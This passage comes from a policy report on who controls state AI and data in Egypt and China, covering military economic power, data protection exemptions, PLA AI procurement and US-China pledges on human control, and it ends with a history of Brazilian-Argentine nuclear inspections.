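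Military courts have exclusive jurisdiction over crimes related to the armed forces. They can also try civilians for attacks on military sites and, since 2019, on any facility the armed forces protect. If soldiers guarded a civilian data centre, a military court could therefore try a hacker or protester accused of attacking it.

### The army as builder and landlord

*Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations* (Sayigh, 2026) lists about a hundred military companies in Egypt, in businesses ranging from cement to IT management. Around three-quarters of them produce only civilian goods and services. Most have a small share of their market and some survive on subsidies, so they are less powerful than one might expect from their number. Sayigh thinks they serve mainly to reward senior officers.

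Land and construction matter more. The state holds about 94 per cent of Egypt's land, and the defence ministry is one of the bodies that must approve any civilian use of it. Military agencies managed a quarter of publicly funded construction from 2013 to 2018, and between 28 and 38 per cent in the next two years. Private contractors do the building, and the military agency takes a management fee that insiders estimate at 5 to 35 per cent of the budget. The defence ministry also owns 51 per cent of the company developing the New Administrative Capital, east of Cairo, so it receives a share of the rent other ministries pay there.

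Suppose the communications ministry wanted a data centre for 2,000 AI chips. The defence ministry would have to approve the site, and the Armed Forces' Engineering Authority might manage construction without a tender. A military company could then buy the chips and rent them to the communications ministry. Its accounts would show the rent, but outsiders wouldn't know how many chips the company had bought or who else used them. The army would have gained a great deal of control without opposing any part of the AI strategy.

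There is no public evidence that a military company has done this. But that means little, because Egypt keeps the finances of the military's projects, even civilian ones, secret on national-security grounds.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has an $8 billion loan programme with Egypt, has been trying to reduce the military's role in the economy. Its July 2025 review found limited progress in reducing the role of state and military firms, which benefited from tax exemptions, prime land and cheap labour, according to TimesLIVE's *IMF says Egypt makes mixed reform progress, cites state dominance of economy* (2025). Ahram Online's *Factbox* on the March 2026 review describes much the same problem. In July 2026 the IMF again complained of slow progress but released about $1.8 billion, as The New Arab's *IMF unlocks about $1.8 billion for Egypt after reviews* reports. The IMF has mostly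 kept paying despite its complaints, and Carnegie Endowment's *Aiding and Abetting Egypt's Behavior* (2025) argues that it has adapted to the military's economic role.

The government can point to a 2023 law that ended tax exemptions for state bodies. Al Manassa's *El-Sisi ratifies law granting Future of Egypt Authority broad powers* (2026) reports that the law covers military entities and raised 67.4 billion pounds (about $1.35 billion) in 2024/25. Sayigh says military entities are still exempt. The revenue figure doesn't show whether military entities paid, because it combines all the bodies that used to be exempt.

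### Who built, owns, guards and operates the data centres?

Sisi opened the Government Data and Cloud Computing Center, known as P1, on 28 April 2024. It stands on the road from Cairo to Ain Sokhna, on the Red Sea coast, and is meant to be the central store for all ministries' data, according to Business Today Egypt's *President El Sisi inaugurates Egypt’s first national data hub*. It has a closed cloud for ministries in the new capital and a public cloud for online government services.

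Officials have said a little about who built the centre. The project manager counted more than 15 local and international companies (Tag, 2024, *Egypt Launches Pioneering Data and Cloud Computing Center to Propel Digital Transformation*). The centre's director spoke of Egyptian staff and more than 30 international companies (Egyptian Gazette, *Sisi opens government data cloud computing centre via video conference*). The software company Ivanti says it took part (Midis Group, *Ivanti team attends inauguration of new Egyptian Government Data Cloud Computing Center*). None of these accounts identifies a main contractor or mentions the Engineering Authority.

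They also don't say who owns P1, who guards it or who employs the people who operate it. The communications ministry is the most likely operator, since its minister spoke for the project and P1 is part of its digital strategy. The army may still have some control over the site. Sayigh writes that Sisi has put most, and possibly all, national highways into strategic zones where the defence ministry controls commercial use of the land. P1 is beside a major highway, but no public document shows whether it is in such a zone.

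Military leaders attended the opening, but this is weak evidence because generals attend many openings in Egypt. More interestingly, in October 2024 Sisi discussed investment in data centres with the communications minister, the head of the army's financial affairs authority and the head of its signals department, according to the Egyptian Gazette's *Sisi stands on developments of establishing data centers, cloud computing in Egypt* (2024). The finance chief may have been there because the army was going to pay for a data centre, own one or supply the land, and the signals chief may only have been there to discuss cables.

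At the P1 opening, an official also described a second centre that backs up the first, and said it supported AI and had its own 40-megawatt power station. A leading AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 40 megawatts could run more than 25,000 of them, though that is an upper limit. Egypt has not published the number of AI chips in either centre, and most of what officials describe, such as phone services and online forms, runs on ordinary servers.

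The armed forces have their own data centres in the Octagon, the defence ministry's new headquarters, according to New Lines Magazine's *Egypt's Counterrevolution Erects a Monument to Its Own Survival*. So even if civilians fully controlled P1, they would not control the military's computing.

### The exemption in the data protection law

Egypt's House of Representatives' *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2020) created a regulator, the Personal Data Protection Center. The law does not apply to personal data "held by national security authorities", which it defines as five bodies:

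- the presidency
- the defence ministry
- the interior ministry, which runs the police
- the General Intelligence Service
- the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption agency

These bodies, which include the defence ministry, may also exclude other data for reasons they decide themselves. The clause therefore gives the military the power to widen the defence exemption.

The list omits both the Ministry of Military Production, which has about two dozen companies, and the companies that the defence ministry owns. The regulator could argue that a military hotel chain must protect its guests' data like any other hotel, and the chain could reply that it is part of the defence ministry. No court appears to have decided the question.

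The Center cannot demand anything from an exempt body about the data it holds. It can still make demands of a civilian ministry or a private company, which must have a licence, let inspectors in and record who received personal data and on what legal grounds. The law's executive regulations, in force since November 2025, also require organisations to record the data they keep for legal or national-security reasons, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Regulations of the Personal Data Protection Law*. Organisations had a year to comply, so there has hardly been time for enforcement.

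Security bodies can also make demands through the regulator. If one asks, the Center must tell a ministry or company to amend, erase, withhold or restrict personal data, and the recipient must obey. The Center must also forward every data breach report to the security authorities, and under the new regulations it works out with them how to handle these reports.

Four of the five exempt bodies, all except the presidency, have seats on the Center's board. The board has eleven members and decides by a two-thirds majority of those present. When all eleven attend, a decision needs eight votes, so the four can block it if they vote together.

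### Following one camera recording

P1 supports 14,000 cameras inside and outside government buildings, according to Tag. Suppose one films a nurse protesting about her pay outside the health ministry, and the police want to identify her. There is no public evidence that P1's recordings reach the police, so this example only shows what the 2020 law would require.

An image that identifies the nurse is personal data. If the health ministry runs the camera, it needs a legitimate purpose for filming her and a licence to film in a public space. To analyse her face, it would need another licence and her written consent, unless a law expressly allowed it. But the 2020 law also exempts data that an organisation processes "pursuant to a legal provision". If another law requires ministries to film their entrances, these requirements might not apply.

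The recording then goes to P1. A civilian operator storing it for the ministry also needs a licence, and must delete or return the recording when the work is finished. If the defence ministry ran P1, it could argue that it held the recording itself and that the storage was therefore exempt. Without more information about P1's operator, it is unclear which law applies to the data stored there.

Next, the police ask for a copy. The request must be in writing and come from an authorised party or rest on a legal instrument. The health ministry has to check the supporting documents, keep them and decide within six working days. If it doesn't answer, the law treats the request as refused. The ministry's decision is the last point at which a civilian official could say no, though a junior official might be afraid to. If the police had a permanent connection to P1, they could take the recording without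 asking the ministry.

Once the police have a copy, the two ministries have very different duties:

| Duty under the 2020 law | Health ministry's copy | Interior ministry's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Use it only for the stated purpose | Yes | No |
| Get a licence for face recognition | Yes | No |
| Delete it when the purpose ends | Yes | No |
| Report a leak | Within 72 hours | No |
| Answer the nurse's request to see it | Within six working days | No |
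| Let the regulator inspect | Yes | No |

The constitution protects privacy and still applies to the police, but it doesn't give the regulator a right to check what they do.

Suppose the software confuses the nurse with someone else, and the police tell the health ministry that she is a security risk. The ministry must make sure the personal data it holds is accurate, but it has no way to check the police file. She could complain to the Center, which has 30 working days to decide. Its staff could learn from the health ministry's records that the police had received the recording, but they could not find out why the software had matched her. The interior ministry could also have the Center order the health ministry to withhold or erase her data, which might remove the only evidence she could use.

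### Does the army control Egyptian AI?

The army almost certainly controls the AI it uses. The claim that it also controls the AI used by the rest of the state is harder to defend, because other institutions might control that AI.

President Sisi is the strongest of them. Sayigh describes him as having overall authority over state investment, though he depends on the army's support. Sisi can also take business away from military bodies. The Future of Egypt Authority, a development agency that began under the air force, has taken over farming projects from an older defence ministry conglomerate. It also displaced the leading rice exporter, whose owner probably represents the commercial interests of Military Intelligence.

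In July 2026 a new law moved the Authority from the defence ministry to the presidency, according to Egyptian Streets' *El-Sisi Ratifies Law Restructuring Future of Egypt Authority* (2026). Both the ministry and the presidency are exempt from the data protection law, so the move may not change how the Authority must handle personal data.

The Authority is best known for farmland, but Sayigh reports that the draft law extended its activities to communications and information technology. *Future of Egypt bill heads to parliament amid concerns over sweeping powers* (El-Eissawy, 2026) reports that one opposition member of parliament, Irene Saeed, said the Authority's new powers also included access to government data. The final law lets the president transfer state assets to one of the Authority's funds without parliament's prior approval. He could presumably transfer P1 too, if the state owns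 it. Only the parties to the deal could then ask a court to cancel it, unless one of them had a final criminal conviction in a public-funds case.

Members of parliament amended the bill to gain oversight of the Authority's development zones and removed a clause that would have made the treasury pay the Authority's taxes. They failed to stop the asset transfers, which suggests that civilian politicians had less influence over what the Authority could own than over what it would cost.

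This episode supports the view that the president is in charge, but formally moving an agency may not make it less military. An air force colonel, Bahaa el-Ghannam, has run the Authority during its rapid growth. Sisi's final term ends in 2030, and Sayigh expects him to seek a constitutional amendment so that he can run again. He would need the army's support for that, which gives him a good reason not to take too much away from it.

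The intelligence services could have a lot of control without owning any data centres. In *The President's Men?* (2016), the campaign group Privacy International reported that a secret unit called the Technical Research Department had bought phone-interception equipment and spyware from European companies. It linked the unit to the General Intelligence Service. The report is good evidence of surveillance, but it is old and does not cover AI. It is not known whether the service can search P1, but if it can, it may have more power over the data than the ministry that stores it.

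Foreign companies are the least likely of the candidates to control advanced AI in Egypt. Sisi said at the opening of P1 that Egypt used to store its data abroad at great cost, so foreign cloud companies have probably lost influence. Ivanti and other suppliers could still cause trouble by withholding updates, and Microsoft and Capgemini help train Egyptian staff. There is no sign that any of them decides how the government uses AI.

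I think the evidence fits a system in which the president makes the largest decisions and the army is the partner he most needs to keep. The communications ministry has a substantive role within that system. In the table below, "documented" and "inferred" mean the same as they do for Pakistan.

| Question | Civilian bodies | Presidency, armed forces and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who obtains compute? | The communications ministry for P1 (inferred) | The defence ministry for the Octagon (inferred); purchases by military companies are unknown |
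| Who holds the data? | The ministries, through P1 (documented) | Each body holds its own (documented); access to P1 is unknown |
| Who chooses the models? | The AI council sets priorities (documented); ministries choose products (inferred) | Unknown |
| Who authorises use? | Each ministry, with a licence for sensitive data (documented) | Each body for itself (inferred) |
| Who can test or stop a system? | The Center can inspect and suspend licences (documented); whether it has done so is unknown | The president and commanders (inferred); no independent body |
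| Who investigates harm? | The Center and the economic courts (documented) | Military courts, for crimes related to the armed forces (documented) |
| Who makes and carries out international commitments? | Parliament approves treaties (documented) | The president concludes them (documented); who orders the army to comply is unknown |

Publishing P1's ownership papers and operating contract would answer several open questions without revealing anything about the army's weapons. The IMF could ask for them. It already presses Egypt about what military companies own and earn, and a list of those companies' data centres, with the power supply of each, would be a small addition to its requests.

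## China: an army that answers to the party and not to the ministries

The Chinese Communist Party commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA) through a party body, the Central Military Commission, and can remove generals it distrusts. China is therefore a comparison case, not a military-dominated state. But as in Pakistan and Egypt, the ministries that foreign governments usually deal with do not command the army, and in China that includes the defence ministry. Chinese companies also develop frontier models, so the PLA can get them at home, while the other armies have to import them.

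### Who commands the army?

The party's Central Committee chooses the Central Military Commission, which commands all the services. The ministries answer instead to the premier, who runs the cabinet, known as the State Council. The defence ministry belongs to the cabinet and mainly handles relations with foreign armed forces. The post of defence minister carries no authority to order a unit to switch off a targeting system.

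China also has a state Central Military Commission, which the legislature appoints. Li (2026) explains in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* that the two commissions share members and that the party's commission has the real power. Li wrote for The Epoch Times, which is hostile to the party, but few specialists would dispute this point.

Xi Jinping heads both lines, as the party's general secretary, the country's president and the chairman of both commissions. One person does not always hold all these posts. Hu Jintao became president in March 2003, but his predecessor, Jiang Zemin, chaired the party's commission until September 2004. During those 18 months, China's president could make promises to foreign leaders but did not yet command the army.

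The commission had seven members after the party congress of 2022 and now has two active members. In January 2026 the party put two of its generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation. The legislature removed both from the state commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In late October the Central Committee confirmed that the party had expelled both men and 14 other officers, and the meeting's communiqué lists no new commission members. The remaining members are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, whom the Central Committee promoted to the Politburo at the same meeting, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang Shengmin also helps to run the army's internal discipline system.

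The purges are strong evidence that the party controls its officers. In Feaver's terms, the party punishes its agents severely and often, and they have been unable to stop it. Li cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, that the party had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. In Pakistan, by contrast, removing Munir would take two-thirds of parliament.

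It is less clear what the officers had done. The official charge of serious violations of discipline and law can cover bribery or disloyalty, and the party has published little evidence. If the generals had been ignoring Xi's orders, then his control had failed for some time before the purges restored it. The purges also concentrate authority in one man, which Weeks linked to more frequent disputes.

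The many dismissals could also make decisions harder to carry out. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts in August. Xi could order the army to keep a human in charge of some AI system, but someone would have to turn the order into technical rules and check that units obey them. A two-member commission could probably do little of this itself.

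### How the army obtains AI

Since 1978, Chinese leaders have tried to make civilian and military industry help each other. Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced a broader strategy, military-civil fusion, in 2007, and Xi made it a priority. The strategy is meant to open military contracts to civilian companies and universities and move their technology into the army.

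*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, provides the best public evidence on how this works for AI. The researchers collected PLA notices announcing contract winners between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and language models to pick out 2,857 notices related to AI, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of AI is broad and includes drones, simulators and logistics software as well as language and vision models.

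In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers then looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

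The old defence industry still gets the most money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. But companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010.

Companies that report no state ownership may still have ties to the state. The researchers relied on companies' own reports and expect that many have informal or hidden ties. Sichuan Tengden, for example, counts as a nontraditional supplier, but a former engineer at a state aircraft institute founded it, and two regional governments invested in it. It has sold the PLA a complete combat drone, a kind of sale that only state-owned companies used to make.

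The data probably also miss the most important contracts, because they exclude classified purchases. About a quarter of the notices list no price, and the listed prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so the best comparison over time covers May to December. In those months the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent, although the study gives 16.

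*China's Military AI Wish List*, a second CSET study, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. The requests cover every domain of warfare and include decision-support systems and software that combines data from different sensors. A request shows that someone in the army wanted a product, but not that it was delivered or worked.

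Some of the suppliers have large civilian businesses or international reputations. iFlytek Digital, which executives of the speech-recognition company iFlytek appear to control, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, by CSET's count. A newspaper article carried by Magzter describes several of the university's projects, including AI to track fast-moving targets and a maritime "kill web", a network that connects many sensors to many weapons. The university also does research with foreign partners, so a foreign laboratory could be working with the same department as the Chinese navy.

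The ministries have more influence over some of the sellers in these contracts than over the buyer, the army. The industry ministry oversees seven universities with close military ties, which together won 114 of the contracts. It could presumably discourage one of them from bidding, but the PLA could go to another supplier. The party has authority over both sides. The October communiqué also confirmed the expulsion of Jin Zhuanglong, a former industry minister who had earlier helped run the party's office for military-civil fusion.

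The army can use an open-weight model without a contract. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. A year later Reuters found that about a dozen PLA tenders mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has released leading models under a licence with almost no restrictions. Neither report shows that commanders rely on these models in operations.

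Chips are a tighter constraint because the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China. In 2022 the United States blacklisted a Nanjing institute of China Electronics Technology Group, citing the institute's work on AI chips for the military. But McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the universities and newer companies in their data were not under US sanctions. An exporter that checks only for well-known arms makers would miss most of them.

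### Do China's AI rules reach the army?

China regulates public chatbots more closely than most countries do. Its main rules for them, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other civilian bodies. Companies must obtain training data lawfully and prevent their models from producing banned content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

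The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An army headquarters that runs a model on its own servers also seems to fall outside them.

Suppose a company offers a chatbot on phones and installs the same model at a naval base to summarise intercepted radio messages. The regulator can require tests of the phone version and order the company to correct it, but it has no such power over the base. The tests would also be of little use to the navy, because they mostly concern political and other prohibited content, such as discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A model could pass them and still invent a submarine's position when summarising a message.

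Other laws more explicitly leave military systems to the Central Military Commission. Under China's Data Security Law, the commission writes the rules for protecting military data, and under the Cybersecurity Law it does the same for military networks. These clauses exempt defence from the civilian rules, but a party body decides what replaces those rules. In Egypt, the defence ministry can widen the exemption.

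The commission does not appear to have published general rules for testing military AI, but the PLA does pay for some testing. McFaul and colleagues found a contract for Beijing Jiaotong University to develop software that analyses uncertainty in systems that learn by trial and error. This suggests that someone in the army worries about unreliable AI, but it is not evidence that anyone outside the army sees the results.

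The seven control questions have these answers for China, with "documented" and "inferred" meaning the same as for Pakistan:

| Question | Ministries and civilian regulators | Party and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who obtains compute? | Companies and state laboratories, under government plans (documented) | The PLA (inferred); quantities unknown |
| Who holds the data? | Ministries and companies (documented) | The PLA, under the commission's rules (documented) |
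| Who chooses the models? | Companies, within the regulator's limits for public services (documented) | The PLA units that issue tenders (documented) |
| Who authorises use? | The internet regulator, for public services (documented) | The commission and commanders (inferred) |
| Who can test or stop a system? | The internet regulator, for public services (documented) | The commission (inferred); no independent body |
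| Who investigates harm? | Regulators and civilian courts (documented) | Military courts and discipline bodies (inferred for AI) |
| Who makes and carries out international commitments? | Ministries negotiate (documented) | Xi can order the army to comply (inferred); no public order on AI |

### Can Chinese diplomats make promises for the army?

China's foreign ministry cannot give orders to the army, so its promises about military AI have an effect only if the Central Military Commission agrees and tells the army to comply. Two episodes suggest that the ministry and the army can be very poorly coordinated, although neither proves that the army disobeyed the party.

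On 11 January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. At the time, Chinese diplomats were calling for a treaty against weapons in space. When foreign governments asked about the test, the foreign ministry at first had nothing to tell them and confirmed it only on 23 January. Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, wondered publicly how far up the Chinese government people had known about the test and approved it. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *China's Space Odyssey* (2007) that the army had probably gone ahead without consulting important parts of the foreign-policy bureaucracy.

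Hu Jintao, who chaired the Central Military Commission by then, may still have approved the test. The missile had already flown in 2005 and 2006, and a programme with several launches would be hard to hide from him. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, in *Understanding China's Antisatellite Test* (2008), described a long-running technical programme and leaders who had not expected such a strong foreign reaction. Hu might also have approved the programme without knowing the launch date. Whatever Hu knew, the foreign ministry could not speak for the army for almost two weeks.

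American officials have also had trouble reaching Chinese officers by phone. After a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to find someone who would answer. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with China's defence minister the same day, but China refused. The minister had already left the party's military commission, so he would have had little authority to settle anything.

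The PLA's later refusals look more like party policy than like officers ignoring the civilians who set up these lines. In August 2022 the foreign ministry itself announced that China was cancelling several sets of military talks in retaliation for US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. High-level military talks resumed after Xi agreed to them when he met President Biden in November 2023.

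Strict party control could even cause some of the silence. A duty officer who picks up the phone during a crisis may not be allowed to say anything until the leadership has chosen a position. Washington could not tell whether the army was refusing to answer or lacked permission to, and either would be dangerous in a fast-moving incident.

A promise from Xi should therefore count for more than one from the foreign ministry, because he chairs the commission that commands the army. He can bind the PLA to it, which Pakistan's prime minister perhaps cannot do with Munir. But foreigners would have little way to know whether Xi had ordered the army to keep the promise, and he could withdraw the order without telling them.

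### What Xi has agreed with Biden and Trump

When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment so far, and both governments included it in their published summaries of the meeting. It is a political statement rather than a treaty, so it has no inspections, and it does not define human control. An AI system could still detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. That person might have little control over the outcome if they had three minutes to decide and no information beyond what the system provided.

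During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text used "AI". The quoted passages do not mention the armed forces or define an incident, so the term could cover a collision involving a military drone or a company's AI agent breaking into foreign computers.

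Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a longer quotation, in which Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This second statement is narrower, since a drone that picks its own target in a border skirmish would break the rule that humans are always involved but might not count as a major military action.

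China's published version is much more general. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two men, and doesn't mention military decisions.

| Meeting | What the American side said | What the Chinese side said | Written down? |
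|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Yes, by both |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel on "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel on "AI" | Yes, by both |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans are always involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always stay under human control | The general wording, by China |

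Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things that their officials leave out of the public summary, and China might not want to publish a limit on its army. But Xi could also have made only his general remark about human control, which Bessent mistook for a military commitment. The two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If the military commitment is real, that plan would be an obvious place to record it.

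### Do officers take part in the AI dialogue?

China and the United States discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led for China and Bessent for the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and technology officials from both countries had already held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. No published account names a Chinese military officer as a participant in either meeting.

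The four Chinese officials whom Xinhua names at the Shenzhen meeting, including He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, were also civilians. Xinhua's list ends with "and others", and there is no full list of participants for the New York talks either, so a military officer may have attended one of them. The second round of the dialogue was due in November, but neither government appears to have said publicly whether it took place.

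The lack of named officers is weaker evidence than it looks. A treasury secretary led the American delegation in New York, and that doesn't mean the Pentagon is beyond President Trump's control. The party could also have cleared He's position with the Central Military Commission beforehand, and a civilian delegation with the commission's approval could promise more than a general without it.

Officers from the two countries do meet separately. They held maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Xi and Trump were meeting in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that they reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The published summary doesn't mention AI. The officers may therefore not be discussing it, and the separate talks on AI may not include anyone who operates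 military systems.

This division could matter for the incident channel. Suppose an uncrewed Chinese navy boat steers itself into the path of an American destroyer. If the channel leads to the commerce ministry, an official there would have to find someone at the Central Military Commission who knows whether the boat is following an order or malfunctioning. The Americans could use the existing defence telephone link, but the officer who answers might know nothing about the software. Neither government has published who would answer the new channel or whether that person could reach the boat's commander.

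## Brazil, Argentina and Iran: inspecting nuclear programmes run by armed forces

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. It relies on safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that most countries accept under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Some of the programmes it has tried to inspect belonged to armed forces. In Brazil and Argentina, inspectors now visit plants that military officers began in secret. In Iran, they have not seen the main enrichment sites since June 2025.

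### The programmes begun under military rule

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. The same machines can produce either level, so neighbouring states have reason to worry about any uninspected enrichment plant.

Naval officers headed Argentina's atomic energy commission for most of the period from 1952 to 1983. After the 1976 coup, the commission secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. The outgoing junta revealed the plant in November 1983, weeks before the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office.

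Officers ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985. They bought reactors from West Germany under IAEA safeguards that covered only the imported technology and materials. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had joined the NPT, so neither had to declare what it built by itself. In the late 1970s Brazil's armed forces used this gap to start a second, secret programme. The navy and a civilian institute in São Paulo developed centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas by spinning it very fast, and first enriched uranium in 1982. The air force drilled a deep shaft at its Cachimbo base in the Amazon region. A newspaper exposed the shaft, which looked like a nuclear test site, in 1986.

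Brazil's armed services had different aims. According to Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, some officers hoped for a bomb one day, but they were never dominant. The navy won the struggle for money and authority, and it argued against weapons because it wanted reactors for submarines. This gave it a non-weapons reason to enrich uranium, though Argentina could hardly have confirmed that from outside.

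### From a generals' agreement to inspections

The military presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Jorge Rafael Videla and João Figueiredo, signed the first major nuclear cooperation agreement between their countries in 1980. The two countries had just settled a long dispute over the Itaipu dam, and both resented the restrictions nuclear exporters were placing on them. The agreement led to informal meetings of technical experts, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*.

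The agreement is evidence that generals can cooperate with a rival. It is much weaker evidence that they would admit a rival's inspectors, because it did not provide for inspections and both secret enrichment projects continued after it was signed.

Cooperation grew once civilians had taken over in both countries. In 1985 Alfonsín and Brazil's new president, José Sarney, committed their countries to purely peaceful uses of nuclear technology. They then visited each other's sensitive sites. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín went to the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in April 1988. The visits got officers used to letting the other side in, although they were no substitute for technical inspections.

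Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, made the arrangement binding. A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* recalled five or six meetings in 1990 to prepare a common system, under which anyone handling nuclear material would have the same rights and duties in both countries. The drafters at first expected the two national commissions to inspect each other without creating a new organisation.

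In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In December they signed an agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency that put all nuclear material in both countries, including material held by the Brazilian navy, under international safeguards.

### How the mutual inspections work

ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. An inspection has three stages:

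1. The inspectors go to ABACC for a briefing on the facility and collect measuring equipment and numbered metal seals.
2. At the facility, with the operator always present, they compare the records with the material, for instance by counting containers, weighing them and taking samples. They also check the seals from earlier visits, which show whether anyone has opened a container since.
3. Afterwards they write a report, enter their data in a database, and return the equipment along with any seals they have removed or not used.

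ABACC's list of facilities includes five enrichment plants, eight power reactors and eleven plants that convert uranium or make fuel.

Exchanging inspectors addresses a problem seen in Pakistan, where the army chief can retire a subordinate who raises an awkward question. A Brazilian admiral cannot retire an Argentine inspector, whose country would suffer most from a Brazilian bomb. The two countries could still agree to overlook each other's violations, which is one reason for the IAEA to inspect as well and reach its own conclusions.

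### The dispute over the centrifuges at Resende

In April 2004 Brazilian officials stopped IAEA inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge parts at a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. A civilian state company runs the plant, but the navy developed the centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil said the centrifuges were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier machines and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it.

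Others suspected that Brazil was hiding something. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil secretly obtained the design from the European company Urenco or from Pakistan. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, a 2004 article in *Science*, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran.

Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing its centrifuges, because uranium does not disappear. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If the product is 4 per cent uranium-235 and the waste is 0.25 per cent, about 123 kilograms of product and 877 kilograms of waste should come out. If the operator shows only 110 kilograms of product, the inspectors can ask about the other 13 kilograms.

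But the accounts would still balance if someone fed undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and removed the product the same way. The inspectors therefore needed to see how the pipes ran, even if not the machines.

The settlement followed this distinction. In October 2004 Brazil let inspectors view the pipes and valves while panels hid the other components. IAEA technicians checked the plant's design from 16 to 18 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA then accepted the inspection plan. Brazil opened the plant in May 2006. The inspectors could check for diversion but could not settle the rumours about where the design came from, and the panels probably made it harder to estimate how much uranium the plant could enrich.

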